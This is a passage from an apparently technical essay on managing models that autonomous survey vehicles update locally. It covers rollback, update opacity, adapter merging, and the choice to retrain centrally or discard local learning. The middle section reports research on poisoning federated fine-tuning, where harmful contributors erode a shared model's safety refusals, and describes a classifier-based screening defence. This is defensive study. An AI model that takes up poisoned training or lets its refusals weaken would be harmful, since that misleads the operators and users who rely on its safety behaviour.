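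All this depends on a copy of the approved version that neither the model nor the training program can overwrite, like the read-only image on the CubeSat. A second copy protects against damage, and the vehicle should check either copy's fingerprint before loading it. The rollback should add an entry to the record and delete nothing, because the company will want to examine the version that failed. The vehicle should also stop using the recordings made since the restored version, because it could otherwise learn the same bad lesson again the next night.

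### What a rollback leaves in place

Restoring the weights leaves the vehicle's notes unchanged, and the notes alone can weaken its refusals. It also can't undo what the vehicle has already done, such as drilling in the wrong place or sending a false reading to another vehicle. Lonkar notes that the outside actions of agents in general may be irreversible. If other vehicles copied its notes or trained on its recordings, they still carry its mistakes, and the company has to use the records to find out which vehicles are affected.

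A rollback also affects people who have adapted to the model's behavior. Suppose scientists travel with one of the vehicles and learn over 60 days that it stops early on wet gravel, so they no longer watch the ground closely. After a rollback, the vehicle no longer stops early. Hatherley named this kind of problem *update opacity* in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), meaning that even experts cannot say why a model's output for the same input differs from an earlier version's.

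Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that users' trust can remain based on a version that no longer exists. An explanation of the change may never have been recorded, may be in a file the user cannot reach in time, or may be too technical to help. The same problem arises when two copies of what looks like one system behave differently, so a scientist who moves from one vehicle to another could face it even without an update.

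Reporting every change would make the important ones easy to miss, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for telling users about changes that affect how much they should rely on a system. The company could find these changes with the comparison of decisions described earlier. Before the restored version drives, the company could run it and the local version on recent recordings and give the scientists a short list of differences, starting with "no longer stops early on wet gravel". If a rollback happens during the blackout, the vehicle's own screen needs to show the same notice.

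### Merging fifty adapters

Merging could keep what all the vehicles learned, but averaging copies that have drifted apart on different terrain may produce a model that suits none of them. With adapters, averaging each grid separately also gives the wrong result, because an adapter's effect is the product of its two grids. If one adapter multiplies 1 by 1 and another 3 by 3, their average effect is 5, but averaging the factors first gives 2 × 2 = 4. The exact average of 50 adapters of rank 8 can have a rank of up to 400 and take up about 820 megabytes, though it is still removable.

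A few bad contributors can spoil a merged model. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, August 2025) showed that one bad contributor was enough to bias a shared language model, and that standard screening missed it.

Tao and colleagues measured the damage from openly harmful training data and tried to screen it out. In their January 2026 simulation, ten devices, each with 500 examples, trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B over 100 rounds. In each round, three devices took ten training steps and the server merged their adapters. Some devices had only harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a safety classifier judged safe.

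| Share of bad devices | Ordinary averaging | Averaging with screening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | – |
| 20% | 20.8 | 77.3 |
| 30% | 14.8 | 77.1 |
| 40% | 7.3 | 75.0 |
| 50% | 7.7 | 75.4 |

When 30 per cent of devices were bad, the best of seven established defences reached only 20.6 per cent. Many of these defences look for contributions that lie far from the rest, which fails when harmful and harmless adapters differ more subtly.

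The screening uses a simple classifier, trained beforehand on adapters from known good and bad devices. It looks only at how one of the two grids in each of the first layer's adapters has changed, and estimates the probability that the training data were harmful. The server then gives suspicious contributions less weight:

new model = old model + Σ (nᵢsᵢ / Σ nⱼsⱼ) · Δᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of examples on device i, sᵢ its trust score between 0 and 1, and Δᵢ its change. If the average trust score in a round is very low, the server skips the merge and keeps the old model.

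The classifier became less precise during training because the shared model drifted from the one on which the classifier had learned to recognise harmful changes. In two versions of the method, the server therefore stops revising trust scores after round 20. In the version in the table, each device avoids the problem by training a second, "shadow" adapter, which is used only for screening and is never merged. This doubled the memory needed for training. On a Qwen model, the shadow version reached 96.9 per cent, while the other two reached less than 60 on the same data. Tao and colleagues still list drift over long training as a limitation. The classifier also needs every device to start its adapter from the same random seed, and it works poorly on a different base model.

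The fleet could meet the last two conditions, since the company sets the seed and the model before departure. Training length is the greater obstacle, because a returning adapter has trained for about 500 steps without a merge instead of ten. The company could get round this by doing the shadow training itself. For each of the 3,000 nights, it would train a fresh adapter on that night's recordings for ten steps from the same starting point, then screen the result. At 3.5 seconds a step, the training would take about 29 hours on one processor. Nobody has tested this, and a classifier trained on openly harmful text would not detect a stuck tilt sensor, so the company would have to train its own classifier on examples of the faults it expects.

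### Merge, retrain or discard

Federated learning merges weights mainly because privacy or bandwidth limits keep the server from getting the data. Neither limit necessarily applies once a survey company's vehicles have returned. If the recordings are text, 60 nights of them take up 32 megabytes per vehicle, only twice the size of its final adapter, so merging would save little data transfer even over a slow link. Merging would save more if the recordings included photographs.

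Once the company has the recordings, central retraining is the better choice because it lets the company remove faulty readings, mix in refusals it has checked, and train on all the terrain at once. In the earlier gravel-and-rock example, training on both vehicles' data together would have kept the weight at the best compromise of 8, whereas averaging the two copies after 60 steps gave 6. Central retraining would take one processor about a day, as would replaying the fleet's training. Following Xie's rule, the company should train on what the instruments measured and leave out the returned models' own interpretations, which may contain the errors the company is trying to remove.

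Retraining produces one new model, which needs one full set of tests instead of 50. Discarding all local learning requires no new tests, since the approved version has already passed. This is the right choice if the vehicles crossed familiar ground, or if the company doubts the recordings. To find out what it would lose by discarding the learning, the company can hold back some journeys from every region and compare the approved, merged and retrained models on them. If neither new model is clearly better, the vehicles should leave again with the approved version.
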